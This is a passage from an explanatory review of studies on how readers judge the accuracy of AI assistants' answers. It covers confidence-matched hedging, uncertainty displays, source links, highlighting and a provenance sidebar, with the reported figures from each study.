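
There is little evidence that rewriting answers in the same style keeps style out of accuracy judgments. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) used the model DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite pairs of answers in a humorous style, then measured how much AI judges favoured their own answers. The bias fell from 2.0% to 1.2% for a large Qwen model and from 8.4% to 5.9% for a small one. Rewriting therefore removed 30% to 40% of the bias, and the rest may have come from the content. The study had no human judges, and a model that favours its own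 answers less does not necessarily catch more errors.

Rewriting an answer to change its style can also change its meaning. Belem and colleagues found that models often change how certain a sentence sounds when they rewrite it, so a rater might judge a claim that the original answer never made.

Rewriting answers in a uniform tone would sometimes remove useful information, even if every factual claim stayed the same. Suppose one assistant writes "I'm not certain, but I think water boils at 85 °C on the summit of Everest" and another says plainly that it boils there at about 70 °C. If both answers were rewritten in the same tone, a reader who knows no physics would lose the only cue to which one is right. Whether a uniform style helps readers tell accurate answers from inaccurate ones therefore depends on whether the original tone was a valid cue to accuracy.

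### Wording that matches the model's confidence

The opposite approach is to make tone a better cue to accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in a 2025 study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* by measuring two gaps between a model's internal confidence and readers' confidence in its answers.

The calibration gap concerns how closely confidence matches accuracy. The researchers sorted the confidence ratings into bands, calculated the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, and averaged these differences, giving more weight to bands with more ratings. If readers are 90% confident about a group of answers and only 60% of them are right, the difference for that band is 0.30. The discrimination gap concerns whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUC.

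In the first experiments, 122 people read the models' default explanations. In the next, 179 people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's real confidence. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched that confidence. For GPT-3.5, the matching wording was "not sure" when the model gave its answer a probability of up to 65%, "somewhat sure" above 65% and up to 75%, and "sure" above 75%.

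| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error of the model (lower is better) | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error of readers, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error of readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC of the model (higher is better) | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC of readers, default explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
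| AUC of readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

Matched wording closed about 71% of the calibration gap for GPT-3.5, 48% for PaLM 2 and all of it for GPT-4o. It closed 65%, 35% and 51% of the discrimination gap, respectively. Results were similar in a further experiment with 81 people, in which GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less sure. Matched wording therefore made readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more doubtful.

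The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. The researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best results on the same data, which exaggerates the benefit. Averaged over all the cut-off points they tried, the AUC for readers of GPT-3.5 was 0.649 instead of 0.694, still better than 0.589. Also, no participant used an assistant whose tone was consistently informative. People who did might learn to rely on it more, which would increase the gain, or stop noticing the hedges, which would reduce it.

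Better judgment of the answers did not lead to better final answers. Participants who answered multiple-choice questions themselves did no better when the wording matched, because most didn't know enough to replace an answer they doubted. Outside the experiment, they could have looked up the correct answer.

The explanations also came in three lengths, with medians of 115, 34 and 9 words for GPT-3.5. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence but not their ability to spot errors (their AUC was 0.54 for the long ones and 0.57 for the shortest). The researchers conclude that people were reading superficially and treating length as a sign of accuracy. An assistant that matches its hedges to its confidence may therefore still seem more accurate than it is if it writes at length about everything.

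Models do not match their wording to their confidence by default. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reviews several studies of the problem, and in one of them models gave their explanations an average confidence of 94% regardless of quality. It also describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which Eikema and colleagues developed in 2025 to train models to hedge when they are unsure. The method brought models' wording closer to their confidence.

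### Hedges in medical search

An earlier experiment tested hedges that carried no information about correctness. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, presented under another name. The researchers chose the questions so that half of these answers were wrong. One group saw no hedges. For a second group, a random half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". A third group saw impersonal hedges instead, such as "It's not clear, but". All participants could search the web.

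Participants' final answers were right 63.9% of the time when the AI didn't hedge and 72.8% of the time when it used first-person hedges. Impersonal hedges had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. People who had no AI did best, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time.

The table divides the results by whether the AI was right. An answer counts as accepted if the participant's final answer agreed with it.

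| Answers | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | d' (discrimination) | c (acceptance bias) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |

Within the first-person group, the hedge itself only made people less likely to accept an answer, as expected when hedges appear at random. But this group was better than the group without hedges at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, even when the answers had no hedge. Seeing occasional hedges may have reminded people to check every answer. This explanation is tentative because Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in how often people used links or searched the web, and the acceptance rates come from an exploratory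 analysis of about 100 people per group.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25). A company that competes for users therefore has a reason to avoid these hedges, even if they help.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a similar experiment that found no such gain from showing a model's own estimates of its uncertainty. The 192 participants saw medical questions adapted from the same collection, with answers by GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. Some participants also saw a bar with the model's overall uncertainty, some saw a diagram with an uncertainty figure for each step of the reasoning, and some saw the answer with its uncertain words in red. Participants' final answers were right 65.7% of the time without any display and between 61.7% and 64.8% with one.

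The red words made people agree with the AI more often, both when it was right (88.6%, against 82.7% without a display) and when it was wrong (57.3%, against 51.7%). The diagram did not raise agreement, but participants who saw it searched the web less and opened links for about 32% of answers instead of 56%. They seem to have treated it as a substitute for checking. The researchers did not pick answers with good uncertainty estimates, because they wanted to reflect how such estimates behave in practice, and models are often overconfident even when wrong.

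### Links that nobody opens and confidence that is wrong

Source links help only people who follow them. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues clicked a link for about a third of the answers, but reported relying on their own reading of the linked sources for about two thirds. One said that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, they assumed the answer was right. Warren and colleagues describe another experiment, in which links made people more confident in their answers, while checking the sources made them better at deciding when to rely on the AI. An unopened link can therefore make people more likely to accept an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, as the irrelevant citations in *Search Arena* seem to have done. Quoted passages, like those that helped the Google DeepMind raters, partly avoid this problem by putting the evidence on the screen.

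Readers can notice some signs of error without checking a source. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, and it suggests that software could find and highlight these. This would help with answers that contradict themselves, but not with a consistent explanation of a wrong answer, such as an incorrect boiling point.

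Highlighting can also point readers to the facts that support an answer. *HoT* (2025) reports that such highlights cut the time people needed to check an answer by nearly 25%, but it compares its results with findings that misleading citations lead people to trust wrong answers. Faster checking may not help if people save the time by trusting the highlights. Warren and colleagues also cite a study in which highlighting uncertain passages made people rely less on wrong answers but reject more right ones, which looks more like a change in acceptance bias than in discrimination.

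Matched wording, confidence labels and highlighting of doubtful passages all depend on an estimate of confidence, and all fail when it is wrong. A common way to estimate confidence is to ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. *SpanUQ* (2026) points out that this method assigns the lowest uncertainty to errors the model always repeats. If a model wrongly answers 85 °C every time, the figure will not be marked as doubtful, and a system that matches wording to confidence will state it firmly. A reader who sees other passages highlighted may reasonably assume that someone has checked the rest. Readers also respond to confidence labels that carry no information, as they did in the experiment by Warren and colleagues.

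Even with good estimates, people who see several doubtful passages in a long answer still have to decide which ones matter for their purpose and what to do about them (*U-Lens*, 2026).

### The provenance display

Zhang and colleagues designed a sidebar that shows how much evidence supports a text, for example by marking "5 / 5" claims as verified and listing the sources. In their experiment, 81 people each rated three short summaries on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing from 0 (completely made up) to 10 (completely factual). One summary had the sidebar, one had a "Made with AI" banner and one had neither. Some summaries were true, and others were polished but made up, with details such as a fictional Chinese dynasty.

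| What readers saw | False text | True text |
|---|---|---|
| Text alone | 6.28 | 5.78 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 |
| Provenance display | 3.93 | 8.08 |

Without help, readers rated the false text slightly higher than the true text, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.43). Each participant rated only one unaided summary, so the comparison rests on 81 ratings, 54 of false text and 27 of true text if the three groups of participants were equal in size. By a rough calculation from the effect size, the data are compatible with anything from a 1.6-point preference for the false text to a 0.6-point preference for the true text.

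The comparison is also confounded by topic, because the true and false texts covered different subjects. The only true texts that readers rated unaided were about quantum computing, and the only false ones were about silk or matcha. Readers may find quantum computing harder to believe. If so, they might have judged accuracy better with true and false texts on the same subject.

The display produced a gap of 4.15 points between true and false text, by far the largest of the three. But the researchers had set it by hand, so every true summary showed strong evidence and every false one showed none. Like the feedback in the experiments by Jones's group, the display was never wrong. The result shows that people use a reliable signal when they have one, which is a good reason to try to build one.

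The automatic version is not yet reliable. It splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each, scores the sources, and lowers the score if the model contradicts itself when asked again. In a test on 200 answers, 41 of which another model had judged false, its AUC was 0.535, barely better than guessing. The evidence score alone did no better than chance (0.470). A false claim can appear well supported if many websites repeat it. The self-contradiction check did better (0.601), but it cannot catch an error that the model makes every time. Checking each answer also took an average of 17 to 26 seconds, too slow for ordinary chat. Readers who trusted this version as much as the participants trusted the perfect one would feel better informed but judge the answers little better than chance.
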